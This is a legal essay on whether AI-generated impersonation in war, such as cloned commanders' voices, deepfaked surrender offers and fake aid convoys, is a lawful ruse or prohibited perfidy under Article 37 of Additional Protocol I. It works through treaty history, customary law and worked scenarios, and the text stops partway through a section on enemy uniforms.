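# Ruse or Perfidy? How the Law of War Judges AI Impersonation

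## What the law forbids and what it allows

Under the law of war, perfidy is a deception that invites an enemy to trust in a protection the law gives, with the intent to betray that trust. A soldier commits perfidy when he waves a white flag, waits for the other side to step into the open, and shoots. A ruse of war also misleads the enemy, but it abuses no such protection and breaks no other rule of the law of war. Armies may use ruses such as dummy tanks and false radio traffic.

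AI impersonation can be used for ruses or for perfidy. It means using AI-generated voice, images, video, text or signals to pass as a real or invented person, organization or protected object. The best-known form is the deepfake, which is audio or video generated or altered by AI to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did.

Whether an impersonation is a ruse or perfidy depends on the belief it invites, not on how convincing it is. Suppose a flawless fake video call shows a brigade commander his own general ordering him to turn back, and he drives into an ambush. That is ordinarily a ruse, because his belief that he had received an order has nothing to do with legal protection. Now suppose the enemy sends a clumsy, misspelled text message offering a platoon's surrender, and the platoon kills the soldiers who walk over to accept. That is perfidy of the kind the law prohibits,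 because those soldiers held their fire in the belief that the law obliged them to spare the platoon.

### Where the rules come from

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. It applies whenever there is an armed conflict, whether international (between states) or non-international (between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups). It binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Impersonating a general in peacetime cannot be perfidy, though it may break other laws, such as a fraud statute.

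Much of IHL is in treaties, and the most important one for deception is Additional Protocol I (AP I). States adopted it in 1977 to supplement the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and it covers international conflicts. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it.

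Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, binds those states too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that prepared the first draft of AP I, has given two reasons for studying custom. Sometimes no treaty has a rule on the problem, and sometimes the state concerned has not joined the treaty that does. Both gaps exist for perfidy. The companion treaty on non-international conflicts has no article on it. A committee of the negotiating conference voted to adopt a short one, despite some delegations' doubts, but the conference dropped it from the final text. Custom fills this gap, and *Perfidy and ruses of war*, in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online reference for lawyers, treats the prohibition as binding in both international and non-international conflicts.

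Lawyers prove a custom by looking at what states do and say. Military manuals, the official guidance states give their forces, are convenient evidence, but they do not all agree. The US Department of Defense's manual prohibits perfidy that kills or wounds but leaves room for perfidy that leads to capture, while the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes capture in the prohibition. Luring an officer into captivity by perfidy could therefore be lawful on the US reading and unlawful on the ICRC's. Lawyers also often cite restatements of the law by groups of experts, such as the 2017 Tallinn Manual 2.0 on cyber operations, though these are not binding.

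### Article 37

The central text is Article 37 of AP I. Its first paragraph forbids anyone to "kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy". It defines perfidy as "inviting the confidence of an adversary" so that he believes he "is entitled to, or is obliged to accord, protection" under the international law that applies in armed conflict, "with intent to betray that confidence".

The false belief can thus run in either direction. Onishi (2023), in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, illustrates both. A soldier may hold his fire against a lawful target because he thinks it is civilian, which is a mistake about the protection he owes. Or he may give himself up to an enemy who pretends to accept his surrender and then kills him, which is a mistake about the protection he has. The article lists four examples of perfidy:

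- feigning a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender;
- feigning incapacity through wounds or sickness;
- feigning civilian, non-combatant status;
- feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations, or of neutral states and others outside the conflict.

The prohibition can cover new techniques that are not on this list. According to its report in the conference's official records, *RC records Vol 15*, the committee that drafted the list chose only particularly clear cases and left out debatable ones. The committee also noted that misuse of UN signs is perfidious only where UN personnel have neutral, protected status, and not where UN forces are fighting in the conflict. The ICRC's short summary adds another example, improper use of the red cross, red crescent or red crystal.

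Article 37's second paragraph permits ruses, which it describes as acts that aim to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly, but that break no rule of IHL and do not invite his confidence in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Military manuals list many more, and some of those that Onishi reproduces from the ICRC's study resemble impersonation. They include bogus signal messages, false newspapers planted for the enemy to intercept, radio conversations with troops that do not exist, and the use of the enemy's own passwords, code signs and words of command. An AI system that imitates an enemy radio operator is doing something armies have long done without AI.

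Following the legal scholar Robert Kolb, Onishi distinguishes perfidy, which deceives the enemy about the law, from a ruse, which deceives him about a fact. This is a good first approximation, but it is harder to apply when one lie does both, as when a disguised vehicle looks both harmless and civilian.

The prohibition is narrower than the definition. The drafting committee stated that the article does not forbid perfidy as such, only killing, injuring or capturing by means of it. A soldier may therefore play dead to save his own life, but not to shoot an enemy in the back. The International cyber law: interactive toolkit points out that perfidy that only destroys property is also outside the prohibition. A false medical signal that lets a saboteur wreck an empty radar station is therefore not prohibited perfidy, though it may still be unlawful. Articles 38 and 39 of AP I separately forbid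 the improper use of protective emblems and restrict the use of enemy uniforms and insignia, and breaching them requires no casualty.

### Why the rule exists

A soldier who sees a white flag has seconds to decide whether to lower his rifle, and he will lower it only if he expects the flag to be genuine. Every betrayal makes that restraint more dangerous for the next soldier, so the next people to raise a flag are more likely to be shot. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help him. After a few such killings, nobody comes to help, and people who are truly wounded die without aid.

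Ireland's delegate, quoted by Onishi, made this argument during the negotiations. He said that many articles of the Geneva Conventions worked only to the extent that combatants were willing to apply them, and that this willingness depended on trust that the other side would apply them too. Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), goes further, arguing that a single act of perfidy can permanently destroy the possibility of humanitarian dealings between enemies.

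"Permanently" is a strong word, but the worry has some historical basis. Early in the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942, an American patrol went out expecting Japanese soldiers to surrender, partly because someone had seen what looked like a white flag. More than 20 of the Americans died. The cause may have been confusion rather than a planned deception, but some accounts hold that this episode and other reports of Japanese perfidy made Allied troops more willing to shoot men who were wounded or trying to surrender. If so, the belief that the enemy abused the signs of protection was enough to weaken that protection.

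Ruses do not cause the kind of harm that perfidy does. An officer who falls for a false order learns to check his orders, and his caution does not harm the wounded, prisoners or medics.

### From treachery to betrayed protection

The rule was originally much broader than it is now. President Lincoln issued the Lieber Code, an early codification of the laws of war reprinted in Open Casebook's *Conduct of Hostilities*, to the Union army on 24 April 1863. Article 117 called deceiving the enemy with flags of protection "an act of bad faith, of infamy or fiendishness", and said it might be good cause for refusing to respect those flags. Modern IHL does not allow that refusal, so troops who have met a false surrender must still spare people who really surrender.

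The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade armies to "kill or wound treacherously" and permitted ruses, but did not define treachery. Onishi writes that lawyers understood it as a breach of good faith in general, an idea rooted in chivalry. On that reading, an assassin who spent months befriending his victim could be treacherous even if the victim never thought about the law of war.

When the ICRC began work on a new treaty, it wanted to keep some of this breadth. Its 1972 draft would have treated as perfidy all "unlawful acts betraying an enemy's confidence". States negotiated AP I in Geneva between 1974 and 1977, and several attacked the word "confidence". In the committee debate summarised in *RC records Vol 14*, the US delegate complained that the English text seemed to rest on a feeling of "legal or moral obligation". He argued that the world had no uniform standard of morality, still less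 in wartime, so perfidy should concern legal obligations alone. The British delegate objected that confidence is not an abstract concept in English and has to be confidence in something.

Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom proposed asking whether the deceived person believed that international law entitled him to protection or obliged him to give it. The committee accepted the idea but narrowed it further, to the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. It feared that a reference to international law in general would bring in the UN Charter or local agreements between the two sides. It adopted the article by consensus on 31 May 1976.

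That choice settles some AI cases in advance. Suppose a conscript gets a phone call in which his mother's cloned voice begs him to meet her behind the lines, where a sniper is waiting. Article 37 does not cover the call unless it also leads him to rely on a protection under IHL. Exploiting a son's trust in his mother is not enough, even though most people would call it a vile betrayal.

The law on faked or broken truces is less simple. Onishi accepts that the drafters meant to exclude ordinary agreements between belligerents, but sees room to argue that an agreement to evacuate the wounded is different, because an enemy who relies on it believes that the vehicles he sees carry people whom IHL protects. He also points to a separate customary rule, recorded in the ICRC's study, that enemies must act in good faith in their non-hostile contacts. This rule applies whether or not anyone dies.

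The delegates disagreed most about civilian clothes. The ICRC's draft had listed "the disguising of combatants in civilian clothing" as perfidy. The Democratic Republic of Viet-Nam objected that poor peoples fighting for independence had no means to provide uniforms, and Algeria and the Philippines also wanted the example removed. Spain and the United Kingdom answered that civilians would lose their protection if fighters could attack while dressed as them. The committee kept the example on the understanding that fighters who carry their arms openly during an engagement, and while visibly deploying for an attack, do not commit perfidy. It also changed the wording from clothing to the feigning of civilian status, which matters for AI impersonation because a voice or an online profile can be used to feign a status, just as clothing can.

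Whether states narrowed the rule too far is still disputed. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban. The American delegate had defended the narrow version as a uniform standard that would be easy to explain to combatants. Watts thinks it is instead a "legal algorithm" that suits legal advisers and tribunals better than soldiers, and argues that only a broader prohibition can protect the law of war from erosion. Onishi's example supports him. An army that keeps losing equipment to attackers who pose as civilians has no complaint under Article 37 as long as nobody is killed, injured or captured, but it has good reason to start fearing civilians. Still, states agreed to the narrow text, so lawyers have to judge AI-made fakes by it.

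### What AI impersonation can now do

Voice cloning is the simplest form of AI impersonation. Software learns a speaker's pitch, accent and rhythm from recordings and can then produce any sentence in that voice. A short sample is enough, and senior officers' speeches and interviews provide plenty of material. Listeners expect distortion over a field radio or a bad telephone line, so they don't notice small flaws.

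Fake video used to be easier to catch because a deepfake was a prerecorded clip that could not respond to questions. Software can now put one person's face and voice on another during a live call, so the impostor can respond, hesitate and argue. This weakens the old safeguard of calling back or asking to see someone before acting.

Other fakes work slowly, over months. A language model can write as one invented person in the target's own language, keeping the biography consistent and replying at any hour, while image generators supply the photographs. Such a persona might pose as a fellow soldier, a local resident or an aid worker. The law treats these disguises very differently, even if the same software produces them, because local residents and aid workers have protected status and fellow soldiers do not.

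Some impersonation is aimed only at machines. Ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a false broadcast can make a warship appear on a screen as a freighter. Image-recognition systems can also be fooled. Onishi mentions researchers who got an AI system to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Electronic spoofing is much older than modern AI, which mainly helps to generate false signals that look plausible together and to adjust them as the enemy reacts.

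In the Second World War, the US Army needed a secret unit with inflatable tanks and sound effects to simulate forces that were not there. A small team with ordinary computers can now fake a commander's voice. One operator can run many conversations at once, each tailored to its target, and can produce a false message within minutes of a real event, while people are still confused. A special operations leader warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker 2026). He was predicting the effects of deception in general, and much of what he fears would be lawful.

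AI impersonation does not change the distinction Article 37 draws between ruses and perfidy, but it makes the signs of protection easier to abuse. A soldier who raises a white flag has to show himself, and that risk makes the sign more credible. A synthetic voice can offer surrender over the radio without exposing anyone, and its maker can send it to every enemy unit along a front in one night. Once troops have learnt to ignore such calls, they may also ignore a real offer to surrender.

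## The test, question by question

A legal adviser judging an AI impersonation can turn Article 37 into a list of questions. The adviser first asks whether IHL applies at all. If it does, the International cyber law: interactive toolkit gives four conditions for prohibited perfidy, all of which must hold. The deception must relate to a protection that IHL gives, and it must invite the adversary's confidence in that protection. The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence, and an adversary must be killed, injured or (on the broader view) captured as a result. The adviser then asks whether the impersonation breaks some other rule.

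### Is there an armed conflict, and is the impersonator acting for a party to it?

On the prevailing view, any resort to armed force between states starts an international armed conflict, however brief the fighting and whatever the governments call it. A deepfake released in a crisis before anyone has fired a shot will therefore usually fall outside IHL. *Scenario 15*, from the toolkit hosted by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, analyses a set of invented wartime deceptions. It notes that the law is unsettled on cyber operations that merely disrupt a country's systems.

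States often leave such work to hackers or other proxies. If a proxy starts hostilities against another state, the conflict is international only if a state has enough control over the proxy. Most lawyers apply the "overall control" test, which requires the state to support the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its operations. A stricter test, "effective control", requires the state to control the whole course of the operation. Lawyers still disagree about which test decides whether the state is responsible for what the proxy did.

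The impersonation must also be connected to the conflict. A swindler who clones a colonel's voice to empty his bank account commits fraud, even if the colonel is at the front.

In a civil war the prohibition rests on custom, and the evidence for it is thinner than confident statements of the rule suggest. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Tadić* that the ban on perfidy extends to internal conflicts. It cited a ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, agrees with the result but concedes that there is little or no evidence of international prosecutions. He infers the rule from Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on non-international conflicts, which protects civilians, the wounded and medical staff. Those protections would be worth little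 if fighters could exploit them to kill. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also makes it a crime to kill or wound a "combatant adversary" treacherously in such a conflict. An adviser can safely treat the prohibition as binding in civil wars for killing and wounding, but cannot assume the same for capture.

### Does the message invoke a protection that IHL gives?

Civilians, medical staff, the wounded, soldiers who have surrendered and envoys under a white flag all have protections that a false message can invoke. A protection based only on morality or another branch of law does not count.

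A lie that makes a soldier hold his fire can be perfidy only if it relies on a protection that IHL gives. In one of the CCDCOE's cases, State A hacks State B's force-tracking system and swaps the icons for the two armies. State B's pilots mistake the advancing enemy for friendly troops and suspend their attack, and State B's soldiers on the ground suffer heavy casualties. This is not perfidy, because IHL does not protect soldiers from the fire of their own side. If the enemy had posed as medics instead, the lie would have relied on the protection IHL gives medical personnel.

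### Does it invite the adversary's confidence in that protection?

A target may let an attacker come close because he thinks the attacker is legally protected, or only because he thinks the attacker is harmless. Onishi agrees with scholars who see no perfidy in a bomb hidden in a parked car, because the victim walks past believing there is no threat, which is a mistake of fact. The answer is less clear if the car drives towards the victim, since he may then be wondering whether he is allowed to shoot.

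The answer depends partly on whether the deception is passive, meaning it hides something real, or active, meaning it supplies false evidence. Camouflage is passive, and lawyers generally accept it even in a town. A fighter posing as a civilian is using active deception, because he wants the enemy to see him and misjudge what he is. Almost all AI impersonation is also active, so comparing a fake aid worker to camouflage is a weak argument. Article 37 largely settles the matter for feigned civilian status by naming it as perfidy. Onishi calls this a "legal fiction" because it means a tribunal doesn't have to work out whether the victim was thinking about law or about danger.

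The confidence must also be the adversary's, but the person deceived need not be the person killed. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, whose Rule 122 applies the perfidy prohibition to cyber operations, takes this position. Price (2020), in the Harvard National Security Journal, recounts the manual's example of a unit that tells the enemy by email that it will surrender at a certain place in a few days, then ambushes the troops sent to accept. The unit has broken the rule even if none of the ambushed troops knew of the email, because it deceived someone with the authority to send them.

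Price supports this reading, though he notes that the Manual cites no authority for it. The elements of the ICC crime, however, which Dehn reproduces in *Permissible Perfidy?*, require the perpetrator to invite the confidence of one or more persons and then to kill or injure "such person or persons". Read literally, they would not cover a call that deceives a headquarters and leads to the killing of a patrol. The Tallinn reading better fits the purpose of the prohibition, because a false offer of surrender will make an army stop trusting such offers no matter which of its members it deceived.

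The CCDCOE finds no perfidy when a false message in the Red Cross's name deceives only civilians, because civilians are not the adversary. This holds even if soldiers die as a result. Experts disagree about whether deceiving a computer can count as perfidy.

### Does the impersonator intend to betray that confidence?

Perfidy requires the impersonator to intend to exploit the enemy's reliance on the law. Proving that a voice was fake does not prove this intent, because every ruse involves an intent to deceive. Suppose a surrounded platoon genuinely offers to surrender over the radio, and one of its soldiers panics and opens fire as the enemy approaches. This looks like perfidy, but the required intent is missing because whoever made the offer did not plan to betray it.

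Onishi reads the drafting records as also requiring that the deceiver act in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. This explains why a soldier may play dead to survive, since he does not mean to use the enemy's belief to harm anyone.

Direct proof of intent is rare, so a tribunal will usually have to infer it from the method. Onishi suggests asking whether the method would foreseeably lead a reasonable commander to base his decision on IHL protections. That test is workable for an AI impersonation because someone usually chose the words, and choosing "medical convoy" over "supply convoy" is hard to explain innocently. But a careless planner who never thought about the law of war could also fail the test, and Article 37 requires intent.

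### Does death, injury or capture result?

A false surrender is not prohibited perfidy if the enemy ignores it or the ambush misses, even when the intent is the same as in a successful attack. Corn (2023) argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that this dependence on results weakens the deterrent, and that the law should treat the attempt itself as a violation.

The harm must follow from the deception, but Article 37 does not specify how closely. The ICRC's commentary on AP I, which Onishi discusses, gives the example of a force that uses perfidy only to delay an attack. Nobody is hurt at the time, but people die in the fighting that follows, perhaps because of the delay. The commentary refers to a "permanent controversy" over such cases.

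One approach is the "but-for" test, under which the deception counts as a cause of the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The legal scholar Mike Madden favours this test for perfidy because it is demanding. Onishi points out that it can be absurdly broad, since the attacker's mother is a but-for cause of everything he does. It can also be too narrow. If two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot counts as a cause of his death.

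Lawyers therefore add a second requirement. The Tallinn Manual requires the perfidious act to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury, which excludes remote consequences. Onishi prefers a test of whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. On his approach, the soldier who plays dead, escapes and kills someone weeks later has not killed by perfidy, because he could not have foreseen that particular death when he lay down.

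These filters can still allow a fairly long causal chain between the deception and the harm. In another of the CCDCOE's cases, a false aid announcement draws thousands of civilians to a bridge, reinforcements cannot cross, and the troops waiting for them on the far side die. The CCDCOE thinks the requirement of harm is arguably met, because the deaths were the purpose of the operation and would not have occurred without it. The case still fails as perfidy because the message deceived only civilians. Purpose is a sensible guide to whether harm counts. If a commander fakes a medical convoy to move his guns into position, and they open fire at dawn as planned, the delay should not excuse him.

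### The dispute over capture

Article 37 of AP I covers capture, so the question is settled for a state that has joined the treaty and is fighting an international conflict. The disagreement is over whether customary law also covers capture, which matters for states outside the treaty and for civil wars.

The ICRC's study applies its rule on capture to both international and non-international armed conflicts. The US manual suggests only tentatively that perfidious capture "may not be prohibited". But the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which Congress passed to try enemy fighters, punishes perfidious capture and describes its offences as restating existing law.

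Dehn reviewed the evidence behind the ICRC's rule and found it weaker than the rule suggests. Of the military manuals he sorted, nine follow AP I, while sixteen use older formulas that mention only killing and wounding. Most of the national laws also leave out capture, and only nine of the 25 expressly cover both international and non-international conflicts. The ICRC accepts in its own study that perfidious capture may be illegal without being a war crime. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, confirms that the ICC crime covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture.

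Jackson concludes that the ban on perfidious capture has not become customary law in non-international conflicts. He cites the muted reaction in 2008 when Colombian forces posing as aid workers freed hostages and seized two guerrillas. Dehn also sees why governments might resist a ban, since police routinely use disguises to arrest violent criminals and it is often hard to tell crime from civil war.

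On policy, though, Dehn has the stronger argument for including capture. Whether a perfidious seizure ends in capture or death depends partly on luck and on how hard the victim fights back. After an attack by a fake aid convoy, the next real convoy also meets the same suspicion whether the attackers took prisoners or killed people. Treating capture by deception as perfidy is an old idea. Jackson recalls that the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, in an eighteenth-century treatise, condemned a sea captain for perfidy because he offered the governor of the Canary Islands passage and then held him for ransom.

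An adviser to a state outside AP I, or to either side in a civil war, should treat perfidious capture as legally contested. An adviser to a coalition should also check which members are bound by AP I, because it may prohibit an operation for some of them but not others.

### If any answer is no, does the impersonation break another rule?

Planners often stop once they have ruled out perfidy, but a lawful ruse must break no other rule of IHL either.

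The most likely problem is improper use of emblems, which means using a protected sign for anything other than its purpose. The prohibition covers the red cross, the white flag, the UN emblem and recognised distress signals, whether or not anyone is hurt. Price gives the example of sending out a party under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. He considers this perfidy that Article 37 does not prohibit, while Dehn would not call it perfidy at all. Both find it unlawful because it misuses the flag. An adviser should also check the restrictions on enemy and neutral insignia, the duty of good faith in non-hostile contacts, and the rules that protect civilians.

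The legal scholar Sean Watts divides perfidy into three classes, which Onishi sets out:

- **Simple perfidy** abuses an IHL protection without causing death, injury or capture.
- **Prohibited perfidy** kills, injures or captures, as Article 37 describes.
- **Grave perfidy** causes death or serious injury through the perfidious use of the red cross or another recognised protective sign. AP I puts it among the "grave breaches", its most serious violations.

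Simple perfidy is the hardest to advise on. Article 37's first paragraph does not prohibit it, but the second paragraph, which permits ruses, does not cover it either, because ruses by definition do not invite confidence in legal protection. Onishi argues that the lack of a prohibition does not make it lawful, relying on the Martens Clause, a provision of AP I that keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. Dehn is more permissive and considers it a lawful ruse to pose as a fictional aid mission solely to free hostages, since no recognised emblem is involved and nobody is killed, injured or captured. Dehn's view gives commanders a clearer rule, but Onishi's fits the wording of the second paragraph better.

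An impersonation that passes every question is lawful under IHL. Articles of War's *I Spy* (2025) notes that the Hague Regulations allow ruses and expressly permit the measures needed to obtain information about the enemy. Using a colleague's cloned voice to get an officer to reveal his battery's position, for example, does not violate the law of war.

### One voice, three scripts

Suppose two states that have joined AP I are at war. State A clones the voice of a State B brigade commander and uses it to radio one of that officer's company commanders, who believes the call is real. In every version of this example, State A's soldiers are waiting and kill several members of the company.

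| Question | "Withdraw to the bridge" | "The enemy has surrendered, go and receive them" | "A Red Cross convoy is coming, hold fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict, and acting for a party? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection under IHL? | No | Yes, for soldiers who surrender | Yes, for aid and medical workers |
| Invites the adversary's confidence in it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to betray that confidence? | No | Yes | Yes |
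| Death, injury or capture results? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another rule broken? | None from the voice alone | None obvious | Arguably, misuse of the Red Cross name |
| Result | Ruse | Prohibited perfidy | Prohibited perfidy |

The technology, the speaker and the number of dead are the same throughout. Only the company's reliance on the law changes.

The better view is that the surrender script is perfidy, even though State A never addressed the company as its enemy. One could argue that State A did not breach good faith between opponents, because the company trusted its own commander and not State A's word. But the test in Article 37 is what the adversary was led to believe, and the company believed it had to spare the men it was going to meet. The company will also be slower to believe the next report of a surrender, and the rule exists to prevent that damage.

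In the convoy script, State A's soldiers arrive in the trucks and open fire. It is doubtful that this is also grave perfidy, because the call used the words "Red Cross" but no visible sign. The CCDCOE treats those words as protected in their own right, so using them falsely is arguably unlawful even if the trucks carry only ammunition and nobody is hurt.

If State A takes the company prisoner instead of killing anyone, the second and third versions are still prohibited perfidy, because AP I binds both states. In a civil war, or if State A had not joined the treaty, the result would depend on the disputed customary rule.

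Now suppose that nobody is harmed and the surrender script only delays the company for an hour while State A's troops escape. This is simple perfidy, and it is hard to name another rule that State A has broken. It showed no white flag and used no emblem. It also did not negotiate with its enemy, so the duty of good faith in non-hostile contacts does not clearly apply.

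## Enemy commanders and false orders

A faked order from an enemy's own commander is usually a lawful ruse, because IHL does not protect soldiers' trust in their chain of command. *The new era of disinformation wars*, an analysis on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes a case in which State A makes a deepfake of State B's military commander ordering his forces to retreat from strategically important cities, and spreads it among those forces on social media. The analysis concludes that this will most likely be a permissible ruse, as long as State A breaks no other rule of IHL.

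The soldiers in this example have a duty to obey an order to retreat, but it comes from their own country's military law, not from IHL. As the CCDCOE points out, IHL's rules on fighting do not specifically address how an army treats its own members. The case can look closer to perfidy than it is because the soldiers do feel bound by law and may face a court martial if they ignore the order.

The same holds if the forger invents the commander. A real general's voice may persuade more officers than an invented colonel's, but the forger exploits their trust in rank either way.

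### What military manuals permit

States accepted false orders as a form of deception long before deepfakes. *The Joint Service Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), from the UK Ministry of Defence, permits bogus signal messages and the use of the enemy's "signals, passwords, radio code signs, and words of command". A synthetic voice that says "fall back" on the enemy's frequency is using a word of command in this way. The manual also permits false ground signals that induce enemy aircraft to land in a hostile area, where the crew would normally be captured.

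*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (U.S. Army and Marine Corps, 2019) also permits false messages and the use of enemy codes, signals and passwords. It lists purposes that a ruse may serve, including baiting the enemy into a trap, making him waste resources, and causing his forces to fire on each other. On this view, a force could lawfully use a cloned voice to tell an enemy battery to shell a hill that its own infantry holds.

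The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual takes precedence over the handbook wherever the two conflict. The department announced a revision of the manual in July 2023, in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, so an American adviser should check the current text before relying on the handbook.

Rule 123 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which applies the law on ruses to cyber operations, comes closest to describing a deepfaked commander. Its examples of permissible ruses include "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander", as quoted by Völkerrechtsblog. The 2017 rule does not mention deepfakes, but like the British and American manuals, it allows such orders.

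Both manuals assume that an army can protect itself against ruses. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps explain that forces may use enemy codes and passwords because every army should expect its opponent to do so and take precautions. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly tells forces to be constantly on guard against ruses, but says they should be able to rely on the enemy to keep his promises and respect the law of armed conflict.

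AI voice cloning somewhat weakens this reasoning, because officers can no longer rely on recognizing their general's voice to detect a forged order. They can still use other checks, such as a challenge phrase agreed in person or confirmation over a separate encrypted system. If those fail too, the people harmed are mostly combatants, whom the enemy may lawfully attack anyway. Armies therefore have good reason to change their procedures, but better forgeries are a weak reason to reclassify false orders from ruses to perfidy.

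A false order can still be unlawful because of what it tells people to do. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps forbid information operations that incite violations of the law of war, such as attacks on civilians. Suppose State A fakes a video in which State B's general orders his men to shoot their prisoners, so that it can publicise the massacre. State A has unlawfully incited a war crime, but it has not committed perfidy, because the video does not lead State B's soldiers to rely on any legal protection.

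### A false radio call at Pokrovsk

Soldiers in Ukraine still use traditional radio deception, without AI. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls his first task in a command post on the Ukrainian side at Pokrovsk, on the night of 5 January 2025. His unit knew the Russians were listening to its radio, but not who held a trench its men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help.

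Two minutes later, the thermal camera on a drone above the trench showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians held the position, had intercepted his call and had a prisoner with them. In later fighting, his side repeated the trick, pretending to hold some ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere.

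The call was a ruse. It led the Russians to believe that there were Ukrainian soldiers in the trench, and IHL does not oblige anyone to spare enemy soldiers who are still fighting. A request for help from one's own headquarters involves no claim to protected status either. The call would have been perfidy if Maurin had claimed that he was wounded and wanted to surrender, and his unit had killed the Russians who came to collect him.

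He inferred the Russians' reasons from the timing and the pictures, and he now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in showing that deception works. Neither point affects the legal analysis, since a ruse is lawful whether or not it succeeds.

Maurin spoke as a soldier of his own side and let the enemy overhear. A faked order goes further, because the forger poses as a member of the enemy's army. Manuals treat both as ruses, but posing as the enemy also raises the questions of what happens legally when the victims die because they obeyed, and whether the forger has misused the enemy's uniform.

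### When soldiers die because they obeyed

Akkuş (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* that a fake order can be perfidy. Akkuş thinks the criteria could be met if a deepfaked commander sends troops to a compromised position, where the enemy kills or captures them. The paper is more categorical about a deepfake of an enemy commander ordering surrender or withdrawal, which "clearly constitutes perfidy" because it invokes the protection of soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight).

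The case of the compromised position meets only one condition in Article 37, that someone is killed or captured. The troops move because they think their commander wants them somewhere else. They do not think that the enemy must spare them or that they must spare the enemy. Without that belief, their deaths do not make the deception perfidious, because many lawful ruses are meant to get enemy soldiers killed. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, lists ambushes among legitimate ruses.

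The argument about withdrawal is mistaken about who is out of the fight. Under AP I, a soldier is *hors de combat* if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. A retreating soldier meets none of these conditions, and he knows the enemy may lawfully shoot at him. Akkuş has a much better case about orders to surrender, because soldiers who lay down their arms do expect legal protection.

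Other parts of the article point towards the ordinary view. In one hypothetical conflict, State Y broadcasts that few men are left in a village. State X sends 500 soldiers to capture it, and State Y's hidden troops kill them. Akkuş first calls this perfidy on a literal reading, but then decides State Y could probably defend it as a ruse, since State X could hardly prove that its soldiers entered the village falsely confident that IHL protected them. It would be just as hard to prove this about soldiers who follow a false order into an ambush.

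The article also repeats the retreat-order example, almost as Völkerrechtsblog tells it, and concludes that the order would be lawful under current interpretations. Akkuş calls the retreat order lawful partly because it would not foreseeably injure anyone, whereas the order to the compromised position gets people killed. That difference could reconcile the conclusion with the claim about perfidy, but only if harm alone decided the question, and Article 37 requires both harm and an abuse of legal protection.

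A false order becomes perfidy if it persuades troops that the law of war protects them and the enemy then uses that belief to kill or capture them. For example, a deepfaked general might announce that the two sides have signed an armistice and that his men can safely come out into the open. The UK Ministry of Defence treats it as perfidious to make an enemy lay down his arms by falsely declaring an armistice. An adviser therefore needs to read the whole script, including any reason the false commander gives for the order.

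### "Do not fire, we are friends"

The British manual contains better evidence for a wide view of perfidy than anything in Akkuş. A footnote to its rule on perfidy gives examples of treachery, including one in which attackers call out "Do not fire, we are friends" and then shoot at enemy troops who have lowered their guard. The UK Ministry of Defence considers this especially treacherous if the attackers also wear enemy uniforms or civilian clothes.

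AI could easily reproduce this trick. For example, as its infantry closes in, State A uses the cloned voice of a State B battalion commander to tell his men over the radio to stop shooting because they are hitting their own side. They stop, and State A's soldiers open fire at close range.

The footnote is hard to reconcile with Article 37, because IHL does not oblige soldiers to spare their own side. By the same logic, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps hold that a soldier who fights in enemy uniform does not commit perfidy, because the law gives enemy soldiers no general protection for him to abuse. He still acts unlawfully, because a separate rule restricts the use of enemy uniforms.

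The footnote also fits badly with the manual's own list of ruses, since "cease fire" is a word of command too. The example may come from the period before AP I, when treachery covered breaches of good faith more generally. The footnote's past tense (examples of treachery "included" the false call) slightly supports this explanation.

The better view is that merely posing as a friendly voice is a ruse. The UK Ministry of Defence states that its manual does not commit the government to any particular interpretation of the law, so the footnote does not bind the United Kingdom to the wider view. A British adviser should still get a decision from higher up before approving such a call, because a prosecutor could quote the footnote against the callers.

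### Does a uniform on a screen count as a uniform?

A fake video of a commander will usually show him in uniform. Even if the order is otherwise a lawful ruse, the image might break the rules on enemy insignia. Article 23(f) of the Hague Regulations forbids "improper use" of the enemy's flag, military insignia and uniform, but does not define the term. Article 39(2) of AP I is more specific. It forbids using enemy flags, emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

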